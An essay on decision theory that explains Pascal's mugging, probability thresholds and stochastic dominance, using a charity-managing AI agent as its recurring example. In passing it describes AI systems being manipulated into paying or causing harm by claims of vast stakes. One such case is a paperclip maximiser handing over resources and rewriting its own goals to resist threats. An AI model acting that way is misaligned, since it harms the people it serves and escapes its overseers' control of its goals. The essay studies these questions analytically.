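# Ignoring tiny chances of enormous stakes: probability thresholds, stochastic dominance and AI systems

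## Why a tiny chance of enormous stakes is a problem

The standard rule in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and take the option with the highest total. The rule suits insurance, medicine and most of daily life. It gives strange answers when somebody claims that an immense number of lives depends on a small favour, because a large enough number outweighs almost any doubt about the claim. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and they disagree on whether a rational agent may ignore such a claim simply because it is so unlikely and, if so, on what grounds. The question matters in practice because people now let computer programs make decisions about money, and anyone could manipulate a program that followed the rule strictly by claiming that enough was at stake.

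### A demand on a charity's funds

Suppose that an AI agent manages a charity's spending. A stranger writes to it that 10¹⁵ people (a million billion) will die unless it sends a certain sum of money, which would save one life if spent as planned. The stranger offers no evidence, and the agent is almost certain that the message is a fraud. Its *credence* that the threat is real and that paying would avert it, meaning the probability it assigns to that claim, is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

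Each of the agent's two options is a *prospect*, meaning a list of the possible outcomes of an option with the probability of each. The *expected value* of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Count every life saved as +1 and every death as −1, and the comparison looks like this:

| Option | Threat empty (probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁰) | Threat real (probability 10⁻¹⁰) | Expected value |
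|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 − 10¹⁵ | −99,999 |

Paying gives up one life and averts 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 100,000 deaths in expectation. Paying therefore has the higher expected value, even though the agent will almost certainly have let somebody die for nothing.

One reason to weigh outcomes this way is that it explains why some choices are plainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. She should plainly prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. If a death is worth −100, a full cure +100 and a partial cure +90, B and C each have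 an expected value of 0 and A has an expected value of 90. Smaller chances can matter in the same way. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy. She stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and the cough could be COVID-19. Her sacrifice is reasonable even though it is probably pointless, and the charity agent's reasoning has the same form with more extreme numbers.

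A common argument for the rule is that, over many gambles, the average result is very likely to come close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles an agent will actually face. The charity agent could pay a million demands of this kind, give up a million lives, and still have only about one chance in ten thousand of having prevented anything. Over any number of demands that a charity could afford to pay, refusing is almost sure to turn out better, so anyone who thinks the agent should pay needs a different argument.

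### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that one should live as though God exists, because a believer who is right gains an infinite reward and a believer who is wrong loses little. Critics object that infinite values lead to paradoxes, and that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who rewards only atheists. The mugging is a version of the argument with finite stakes, so the objection about infinity does not apply to it.

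Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post of the same name. In the post, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. The number 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many layers. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large for any useful comparison.

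Yudkowsky chose it as a problem for Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the starting probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. But a very short program can generate a gigantic number, so the stakes in a claim can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a stranger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. One can reply that a full description of the stranger's world would need more than 332 bits, which pushes the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and leaves little expected value. If the stranger offers a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, the same reply works only if the description takes about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, yet the claim fits in one sentence. Hypotheses like these exist whether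 or not a mugger mentions them, and an agent that tried to add up their expected values would get a sum that does not converge.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a short dialogue, which other philosophers have since continued and rewritten. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasonably replies that he thinks he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can deliver any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he might make. The mugger waits for this estimate before naming the reward, which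 is 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

Before Pascal heard the amount, he had committed himself to a credence that covered any amount. Unless that credence was zero, the mugger could outweigh it by naming a large enough amount. The stranger who writes to the charity can do the same. If the agent's credence had been 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, a threat to 10²⁵ people would still have produced 100,000 expected deaths. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that Bostrom's figures were too small to cause the problem, because one could reasonably give a random person less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. That is a fair point about the figure, but Bostrom's mugger could have named a larger one.

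The mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, that the brewery that makes the pub's beer has nearly finished the only vaccine, and that the price of one more pint will keep its electricity on. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has one chance in 10¹⁵ of being true. But the Earth could support about 10¹⁶ future lives, so a £2 pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity dies out later anyway, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

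Most people would dismiss the mugger without quite knowing why. Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that a program that calculates expected value would not do so unless someone programmed it to, and he could not say how. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives a version in which the victim is an AI system that tries to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale, and a credence of 10⁻¹² is enough for the system to hand over some resources. The paper adds that such a system might have reason to rewrite its own goals so that such threats no longer worked on it.

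### When the price is a harmful act

So far the victim has lost a wallet, or the money for one life, but the same reasoning can lead an agent to do much greater harm. Suppose that the stranger promises a reward worth R if the agent does something that is sure to cause a harm H, and that the agent's credence in the promise is p. Doing it has expected value pR − H, which is positive whenever R is greater than H/p. As long as p does not fall when R rises, the stranger can always name an R that is large enough. For example, the stranger might ask the charity agent to cut off a clinic, so that 1,000 patients die, and promise to save 10¹⁵ people in return. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of lives saved is 100,000, compared with 1,000 lost.

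Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell" takes this to an extreme. Satan offers to flip a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets, where Graham's number is far too large to write out. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. He can make the offer about 20 million times before the Sun ends life on Earth, and the probability that the coin ever lands heads is one in Graham's number. The expected number of happy planets is therefore a million, so Pascal accepts, and the near-certain result is a billion years of torture for everyone.

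Balfour's mugger likewise warns that Pascal might have to commit murder if the expected utilities favour it. Banning such acts has its own difficulty. If the agent treats killing as very bad, H rises and the stranger names a larger R. If it treats killing as infinitely bad, no finite reward can justify it, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, small probabilities of breaking the constraint can carry enormous weight. The remotest chance that a grant would lead to a killing would outweigh everything else the charity does, and a stranger could exploit that chance instead.

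### Replies that keep the standard rule

One way out is to put a limit on value, so that no catastrophe counts for more than some maximum and the mugger eventually gains nothing by naming larger numbers. The charity agent would refuse, for instance, if the worst possible catastrophe counted for less than 10¹⁰ times as much as one death. A limit is natural for money, since a person might well prefer a sure million dollars to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque. It is hard to defend for lives, because the value of saving one person does not seem to shrink with the number already saved. A limit of 10¹⁰ deaths is also not far above the present population of the Earth, while a much higher one leaves the agent open to the original demand. If there is a limit on how good outcomes can be, the agent becomes absurdly cautious near it. Once saving n lives is worth more than 99 per cent of the maximum,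 the agent will prefer a probability p of saving n lives to a probability 0.99p of saving any larger number. Kosonen adds that an agent who combines such limits with the view that wellbeing simply adds up will sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some.

Other philosophers think the mistake is in Pascal's credence. Peter Baumann holds that the probability of the mugger's honesty should fall as the promise grows, and if it falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, a bigger promise does not help the mugger. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) objects that if a single magical power would produce any amount, the probability that the mugger has it does not depend on the amount he names. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for lowering the probability that avoids this objection. Among N people, only a handful can ever be in a position to decide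 the fate of all N, so the chance of being one of them is roughly one in N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The charity agent's credence would then start near 10⁻¹⁵, and paying would avert about one death in expectation however many the stranger threatened. But under the penalty a claim matters in proportion to the evidence for it, so if the stranger sent documents a hundred times more likely to exist if the threat were real than if it were not, the agent would again face a hundred expected deaths. For gigantic claims, no evidence is enough. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of people and tears open the sky to prove his powers. The listener must still refuse, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than human senses could ever take in. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory but sees no better starting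 point than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) also have Pascal try lowering his credence as the promised reward grows, but he ends up replacing one formula with a steeper one only to keep his wallet. Their own answer is "many muggers", after the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. The mugger draws attention to the remote possibility that paying brings a vast reward, and away from the opposite possibility, that somebody will give Pascal the same reward because he refused. Pascal has no reason to think either likelier, so the two cancel and he can decide by the ordinary value of his wallet. For the charity agent, the opposite possibility is that 10¹⁵ people will die if it pays. Hiller and Hasan do not extend this to small risks in general. They argue that the slight chance that a car journey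 worsens the climate still counts, because the chance that it helps is smaller. But for the many-muggers answer to work, the two possibilities must cancel almost exactly. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, a gap of 10⁻¹⁵ between two credences changes the expected death toll by one, so the agent's credence in the reverse threat must match its 10⁻¹⁰ to within one part in 100,000. Having no reason to think one threat likelier does not give the agent reason to think them equal to that precision. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2007, and Balfour's mugger also argues that one can tell a catastrophic story about either choice, but the stories need not be equally plausible. Hiller and Hasan allow that if the two sides did not balance, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer.

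Those who find these replies unconvincing can take one of three positions. The first is a threshold rule, which treats probabilities below some level as zero and so removes the stranger's claim from the calculation. The second is a weaker standard than maximising expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues that an agent need only avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. When the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, this standard yields most of the plausible verdicts of expected value. Even then, it does not require the agent to take an option whose advantage rests on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff, so the agent may refuse the mugger. The third position accepts recklessness, which Russell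 and others call fanaticism. On this view, tiny chances keep their full weight, and a large enough gain is worth more than any sure good, however small the gain's probability.

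## The case for ignoring chances below a threshold

About three centuries ago, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small chances as zero to solve a puzzle about a coin game. Modern defenders of the idea give the same answer to Pascal's mugging.

### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli posed the puzzle in 1713. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. A game of one flip pays $2 and has a probability of 1/2. A game of two flips pays $4 and has a probability of 1/4. Every possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected value:

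(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so a player who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. To solve this, he proposed in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", as Kosonen quotes him, however much one might win in them.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a different solution in 1738. An extra dollar is worth less to somebody who already has many, so the game's expected benefit to the player is finite even though the expected winnings are infinite. This may be right about money, but unlike Nicolaus's proposal, which works for any prize, it doesn't solve the puzzle when each extra unit of the prize is worth as much as the last, as may be true of extra days of life.

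Anyone who ignores chances below a threshold needs a number for that threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. According to Kosonen, he chose it because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet later preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about that difference.

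With Buffon's threshold, the player ignores every game of more than 13 flips, because a game of exactly 14 flips has a probability of one in 16,384. Each of the 13 remaining lengths adds a dollar, so the game is worth $13. With Condorcet's threshold, it is worth $17. These figures treat each length of game as a separate possibility, and a later section discusses how to group them. Halving the threshold adds only about a dollar to the game's value, so the exact threshold hardly matters here.

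Buffon's reason for his threshold is weaker than it looks. A daily chance of dying of one in 10,000 comes to about 3.6 per cent over a year, and a man of 56 with a family might well buy life insurance because of it. He ignores the chance of dying today mainly because little he could do about it today would be worth the trouble. Someone who gave every chance its full weight would do the same. People's everyday neglect of small risks therefore doesn't show that they count those risks as zero.

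### Smith and Monton

The modern defence grew out of a game that poses an even bigger problem for expected value. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone again flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of flips n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars, and if it takes an even number, the player loses that amount. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, these numbers come to about 0.69, but in a different order they can add up to anything. Nothing about the game fixes the order, so it has no expected value.

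In response, Smith (2014) argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality does not require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. On his view, every decision has some threshold above zero below which probabilities are rationally negligible. An agent who drops every outcome less likely than one in a million from the Pasadena game has 19 left, and their probability-weighted payoffs add up to 72 cents in any order. Smith reasons that rules for practical activity always allow some tolerance. A carpenter told to cut a two-metre plank has done so even if it is a fraction of a millimetre out, and nobody could follow a rule that allowed no margin. Smith's conclusion is weaker than Bernoulli's, since he holds only that an agent may ignore tiny probabilities.

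Smith accepts that his method conflicts with what he calls evaluative compositionality, the intuitive principle that the value a rational agent places on a gamble depends only on the values and probabilities of its outcomes. If agents may ignore unlikely outcomes, two who agree on every value and probability could still value a gamble differently because they use different cutoffs. Smith argues that his method violates the principle only to a limited extent.

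A critic can agree that rules need some tolerance but object to measuring it by probability alone. A missing fraction of a millimetre is harmless because it makes no difference to the furniture, but ignoring a one-in-ten-billion chance that 10¹⁵ people will die leaves out 100,000 expected deaths. Smith can answer that counting expected deaths assumes that expected value is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. The idea of tolerance alone doesn't settle the matter.

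Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, makes the stronger claim that one *should* treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and then maximise expected value over what remains. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Bernoulli. He argues that people who maximise expected value can face situations where they will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". The St Petersburg game can lead to both outcomes. A player who spends $100,000 of savings on one round has one chance in 65,536 of getting the money back. Suppose instead that the prize is days of life, and that a man with 10,000 days left values each day equally. To maximise expected value, he would give up 9,999 of them to play. Half the time he would win two days, leaving him three days to live. His chance of ending up with at least as many days as he began with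 is one in 8,192.

Defenders of expected value usually reply that the policy succeeds in the long run, but the charity agent could never afford to meet enough demands for that to happen. As *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* points out, the usual form of the argument assumes that an agent faces the same decision repeatedly, with the same options and probabilities. Even an agent with unlimited money might not live long enough. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an offer of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives with a 10⁻²¹ probability of being genuine. If somebody accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, the chance that even one would be genuine would be about two in a trillion.

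Kosonen further concludes that the principle behind the long-run argument counts against maximising expected value. The argument is attractive because it seems right to follow whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, and in cases like these that policy is to refuse. Monton's position is strong on this point.

The reasoning also gives a rough idea of where a threshold might lie. A gamble with probability p is likely to succeed at least once only if one takes it about 1/p times or more. A person who made one decision a minute, for 16 hours a day over 60 years, would make about 21 million decisions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, many would succeed, but if each had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, almost certainly none would. The threshold would be much lower if one counted the decisions of all humanity, which takes far more gambles than one person does.

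Another argument for expected value comes from theorems showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms will act as if maximising the expectation of some measure of value. Kosonen notes that the standard versions of these axioms imply an upper limit on value. They therefore cannot justify giving in to the mugger on the grounds that the mugger can always name a larger number.

### Cut-offs in regulation

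Governments have used thresholds for decades, usually under the name *de minimis*, from the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes the thresholds that American agencies used at that time. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the highest exposure reasonably expected there added less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The Food and Drug Administration applied the same limit to certain cancer-causing food additives, calculating the risk for people who eat more of them than 90 per cent of consumers do. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not regulate a workplace carcinogen if exposure over a whole working life added much less than one in 1,000. For people living near a nuclear reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal equivalent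 to a yearly risk of sudden death from an accident of no more than one in two million. Army engineers designed many levees to hold back any flood up to the size that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in a given year, which amounts to a chance of about 26 per cent over 30 years.

Most of these figures limit each person's risk, not the probability that anyone is harmed. If 300 million people each ran an added cancer risk of one in a million, about 300 would get cancer as a result. An agency that applies such a cut-off may therefore ignore deaths that are practically certain to occur, whereas Monton's threshold applies to events that almost certainly will not.

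Adler asks whether any moral theory justifies the practice, and he begins with an official who has unlimited powers of calculation and wants to do as much good as possible. For any action and any possible outcome O with probability P, the expected welfare that the action produces is

P × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P) × (expected welfare if O does not happen).

As P falls, O counts for less in exact proportion but never suddenly stops counting, so this official would have no use for a threshold. Adler finds that theories based on rights do not support one either. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb that has one chance in ten million of exploding. If it explodes, the player has wronged the victim, however small the risk was.

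The best justification Adler finds for thresholds is that they save effort. No official can list every possible future. Scientists estimating how the risk of cancer rises with the dose of a chemical could fit infinitely many curves to their data, and they have to leave out nearly all of them. But some ways of saving effort are plainly bad, such as ignoring every hazard that gives people less than a one-in-ten chance of cancer. To find out whether a particular shortcut is worth its errors, an official would have to compare it with the full calculation, which the shortcut was meant to avoid. Adler concludes that some thresholds are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for telling which.

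This shows that regulatory practice gives Smith and Monton little support. It does not refute them, because Adler assumes that expected utility is the best account of rational choice under uncertainty, which they deny. A shortcut justified by saving effort has to give roughly the same answer as the full calculation, and ignoring a tiny chance does not when 10¹⁵ lives are at stake. Ignoring the stranger's claim also saves the charity agent almost no effort, since weighing it takes one multiplication. Adler's justification applies better to the countless threats that nobody has made, which the agent could never list, than to the one it has received.

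### Where to put the line

The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of about 200 billion. Kosonen reports that Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, far below anything in Buffon, Condorcet or the regulations. The table applies four thresholds to the St Petersburg game, to driving and to the stranger's demand. The driving column uses an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, cited in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, that the risk of death is about one in a million for every 500 miles driven or 35 miles cycled.

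| Threshold | Price of the St Petersburg game | Shortest drive whose risk of death counts | Charity agent (credence 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $13 | 50,000 miles | Refuses |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $17 | About 3,500 miles | Refuses |
| Cancer rules, 1 in 1,000,000 | $19 | 500 miles | Refuses |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 | 0.4 millimetres | Pays |

People do act to reduce risks of one in a million. They buy bicycle helmets and wear seat belts, and on Adler's illustrative figure of $6 million for a statistical life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $6. A driver who applied even the threshold from the cancer rules to each trip would ignore the risk on any journey of under 500 miles and might never wear a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that drivers should judge the habit of wearing a seat belt rather than each trip. The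 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, well above any proposed threshold. Monton also holds that agents should evaluate repeated decisions together, though he does not say exactly how. The essay adds that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it does not show that people would make large sacrifices for tiny chances. These are good replies to those who cite seat belts in support of paying the mugger, but judging habits makes what falls below the threshold depend on how an agent groups its choices.

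Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion is low enough that an agent would still count the risk that a seat belt guards against, but the agent would also have to count the stranger's threat. A credence of 10⁻¹⁰ in the threat is 200,000 times higher than the threshold, so the agent would count the threat in full and send the money.

This is one form of a more general objection, that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Kosonen, following the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, argues that no threshold would rule out every objectionable choice without also ruling out reasonable ones. If the threshold is just below one in two quadrillion, then a one in two quadrillion chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure good. Accepting that gamble seems no more reasonable than accepting one with a very slightly smaller chance, which the threshold would rule out.

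Monton answers that the threshold is subjective within reason, so no single figure is correct for everybody. This seems acceptable for Smith's version of the view, in which ignoring small chances is optional anyway. It is more awkward for someone who thinks that paying the mugger is a mistake, because a person with a low enough threshold could pay without making a mistake. Another answer is that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between short and tall people. This avoids having to defend an exact figure like 144,768, but some chances will still be clearly above the boundary, and a mugger can use those.

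A smooth boundary has the same limitation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends Monton's suggestion that the weight of a chance should shrink gradually to zero as it approaches the threshold. In a simple version, an agent gives a probability p above one in a million the weight p − 10⁻⁶, and gives anything lower no weight. A claim with a credence of 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ then has a weight of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of its credence. The weight no longer jumps at the threshold, but the mugger can make up for the reduction by naming a number about a hundred times larger.

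It would help if something other than the agent's taste set the threshold. Kosonen discusses a proposal to replace the number with knowledge, so that the agent sets aside everything it knows will not happen and then maximises expected value. Perhaps the charity agent knows that the message is a fraud. One still has to say how probable something must be before it counts as known, and a further difficulty is that new evidence can destroy knowledge.

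Suppose that one lottery ticket pays a large prize for guessing all seven numbers, and another pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. A player holds the five-number ticket, knowing that the seven-number ticket will lose but not knowing that the five-number ticket will. If five of the guesses turn out to be right, the player will no longer know that the other two are wrong, and will want to swap tickets. The swap looks bad today, so the player would pay now to prevent it, even though keeping the ticket was free. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* considers a different source for the threshold, which is uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. This leads to the second defence, stochastic dominance, which does not treat any chance as zero.

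### What a threshold of one in a million discards

Suppose the charity agent adopts the threshold from the cancer rules, 10⁻⁶. Its credence in the stranger's threat is 10⁻¹⁰, which now counts as zero. Refusing is worth one life and paying is worth nothing, so the agent refuses, and it would also refuse if the stranger threatened 10²⁵ people or a number too large to write down. It keeps the clinic open too, because its credence in the promise to save 10¹⁵ people in return for 1,000 deaths is also 10⁻¹⁰. Defenders of thresholds want these results, and the agent reaches them without limiting the value of lives or lowering its credence as the stakes rise.

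Another reason to ignore the charity agent's 10⁻¹⁰ is that acting on it would mean spending money on the basis of an arbitrary guess. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between ignoring small objective chances, like those of a coin, and ignoring small credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. The agent's 10⁻¹⁰ is a credence, and a very rough one. The agent could not tell from an unsupported message whether 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹³ was the better estimate, yet the first implies 100,000 expected deaths and the second implies 100.

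The same threshold also excludes chances that rest on better evidence. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites conservative estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about one in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $50 million grant reduces the risk by one in two million, which the agent treats as zero. A $150 million grant is above the threshold. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, which the essay uses as a minimum, tripling the grant raises the agent's estimate from zero to 150 million expected lives. The essay proposes treating each grant as part of humanity's whole effort, which raises the question of when an agent may add chances together.

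The rule also ignores harms whose probability is below the threshold. An agent following it would give no weight to a one-in-two-million chance that a project kills ten billion people, which is 5,000 deaths in expectation, and would accept the project to save one life. Someone who wanted the agent to do something dangerous would only need to keep the probability of harm below the threshold.

A stranger who wants money can no longer get it by naming a larger number and has to raise the agent's credence in the threat instead, which a good forgery might do. Evidence a little over 10,000 times more likely to exist if the threat were real would raise that credence from 10⁻¹⁰ to just above 10⁻⁶, and the expected deaths from refusing would jump from zero to a billion.

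## The case for letting background uncertainty decide

A threshold rule needs a number, which its defenders struggle to justify. Tarsney's theory also lets an agent disregard chances below a certain point, but it never treats a chance as zero. That point depends on how much the agent would have to give up and how uncertain the agent is about the rest of the world. These results come from the eighth version of Tarsney's paper, dated August 2020. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* still cited the paper as a working paper in 2025.

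### A principle that almost everyone accepts

Tarsney explains stochastic dominance with two tickets on one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket isn't better in every case, because the coin might land heads. But it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching $2:

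| Amount | Chance with the Heads ticket | Chance with the Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| At least $2 | 0% | 50% |

In symbols, option A stochastically dominates option B if

Pr(A ≥ x) ≥ Pr(B ≥ x) for every level of value x, and

Pr(A ≥ x) > Pr(B ≥ x) for at least one level.

It is hard to think of a reason to choose the Heads ticket. Both tickets offer an even chance of at least a dollar. If the seller changed the Tails ticket to pay its $2 on heads, its prospect would stay the same, and it would pay at least as much as the Heads ticket however the coin landed. If only the amounts and their probabilities matter, this change makes no difference, so the original Tails ticket is also better. Somebody who enjoys winning on heads might disagree, but that enjoyment belongs in the value of the outcomes, and the Tails ticket may then no longer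 dominate.

Hardly anyone in decision theory denies that a rational agent should avoid dominated options. The axioms behind expected utility are much more controversial, but the best-known theories that drop some of them, such as risk-weighted expected utility, still rule out dominated choices. Prospect theory describes how people actually choose, yet its first version was replaced largely because it allowed such choices. Disputes about the principle concern unusual cases, such as outcomes that cannot be compared and gambles like the Pasadena game that have no finite expected value. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, defends the principle for such gambles. The charity agent's choice involves only finite numbers of lives, so these disputes do not affect it.

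Most philosophers treat avoiding dominated options as a minimum requirement. Tarsney's dominance theory makes it the only requirement, so an agent may choose any option that no other available option dominates. Tarsney knows of only one earlier advocate of this view, the economist Charles Manski.

On its own the theory seems far too permissive. An agent could choose a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one. The axioms of expected utility theory also permit this choice. They allow utility to be any increasing function of total welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so an agent can be as cautious as it likes about lives. But most people would expect a complete theory to rule the choice out. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to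 replace expected value with dominance altogether, and treats dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. The objection would be decisive if agents were uncertain only about the effects of their own choices. Tarsney's main argument is that they are uncertain about much more, which makes the theory far stricter.

### How background uncertainty creates dominance

A young person choosing a fund for a retirement account cares about her total wealth when she retires, and the fund will be only part of it. Tarsney calls the part that depends on her choice the simple payoff and the rest the background payoff. Similarly, for an agent that cares about the total value in the world, the simple payoff is the value its choice adds, and the background payoff is all the value that would exist anyway. The background is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it seems safe to leave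 it out of the calculation.

Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble has an expected value of half a life. If nothing else of value exists, neither option stochastically dominates the other. The gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of a total of at least 2, which is impossible if we do nothing, but it also gives a 50 per cent chance of a total below 0, which doing nothing rules out.

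Now suppose that the agent is uncertain about the background. Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away by a constant proportion with each step to either side. The agent is 95 per cent confident that the background lies within 500 lives of the middle. Pick any total x. The gamble affects the chance of reaching x in two ways:

- If the background falls short of x by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds, the total reaches x when it otherwise would not have.
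- If the background is at x or less than one life above it, and the gamble fails, the total drops below x when it otherwise would have reached it.

The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching x if

½ × Pr(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > ½ × Pr(x ≤ background < x + 1).

The range on the left is two lives wide and the range on the right is only one. When x is above the middle of the distribution, the left-hand range is also nearer the peak, so it is clearly more probable. When x is well below the middle, the right-hand range is nearer the peak, but it could win only if the probability density there were more than twice as high. In this distribution the density changes by less than 2 per cent over three lives, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching every total:

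| Total, measured from the middle of the background | Chance of reaching it by doing nothing | Chance of reaching it with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −500 lives | 97.500% | 97.507% |
| 0 | 50.000% | 50.148% |
| +500 lives | 2.500% | 2.508% |

The differences are tiny, but they all favour the gamble, and dominance requires nothing more. A cautious agent can no longer defend doing nothing by saying that it guarantees a total of at least zero, because no option does. The gamble gives the agent a better chance of reaching any given total.

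Tarsney makes the same point with a man called Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, who makes only one choice in his life. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. It seems that he may choose either. But suppose that after he chooses, a magic box will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years. His chance of ending up with at least 100 happy years is then 50 per cent if he takes the safe option and about 50.2 per cent if he takes the risky one. The risky option also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. Tarsney concludes that he should now take the risk. He uses the case to answer the complaint that our choices should not depend on facts about distant galaxies that we cannot affect.

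Two other papers support the mechanism. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered it independently and proved a general version in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018). If gambles X and Y have finite expected values and X's is higher, some independent background risk makes X dominate Y. The risk need not be enormous. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they construct one with a standard deviation of $3,525, which they compare to the risks people run from unemployment or changes in house prices. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2024), Mu, Pomatto and colleagues show that under plausible levels of background risk, no theory can have people avoid small favourable gambles while respecting dominance and taking their other risks into account.

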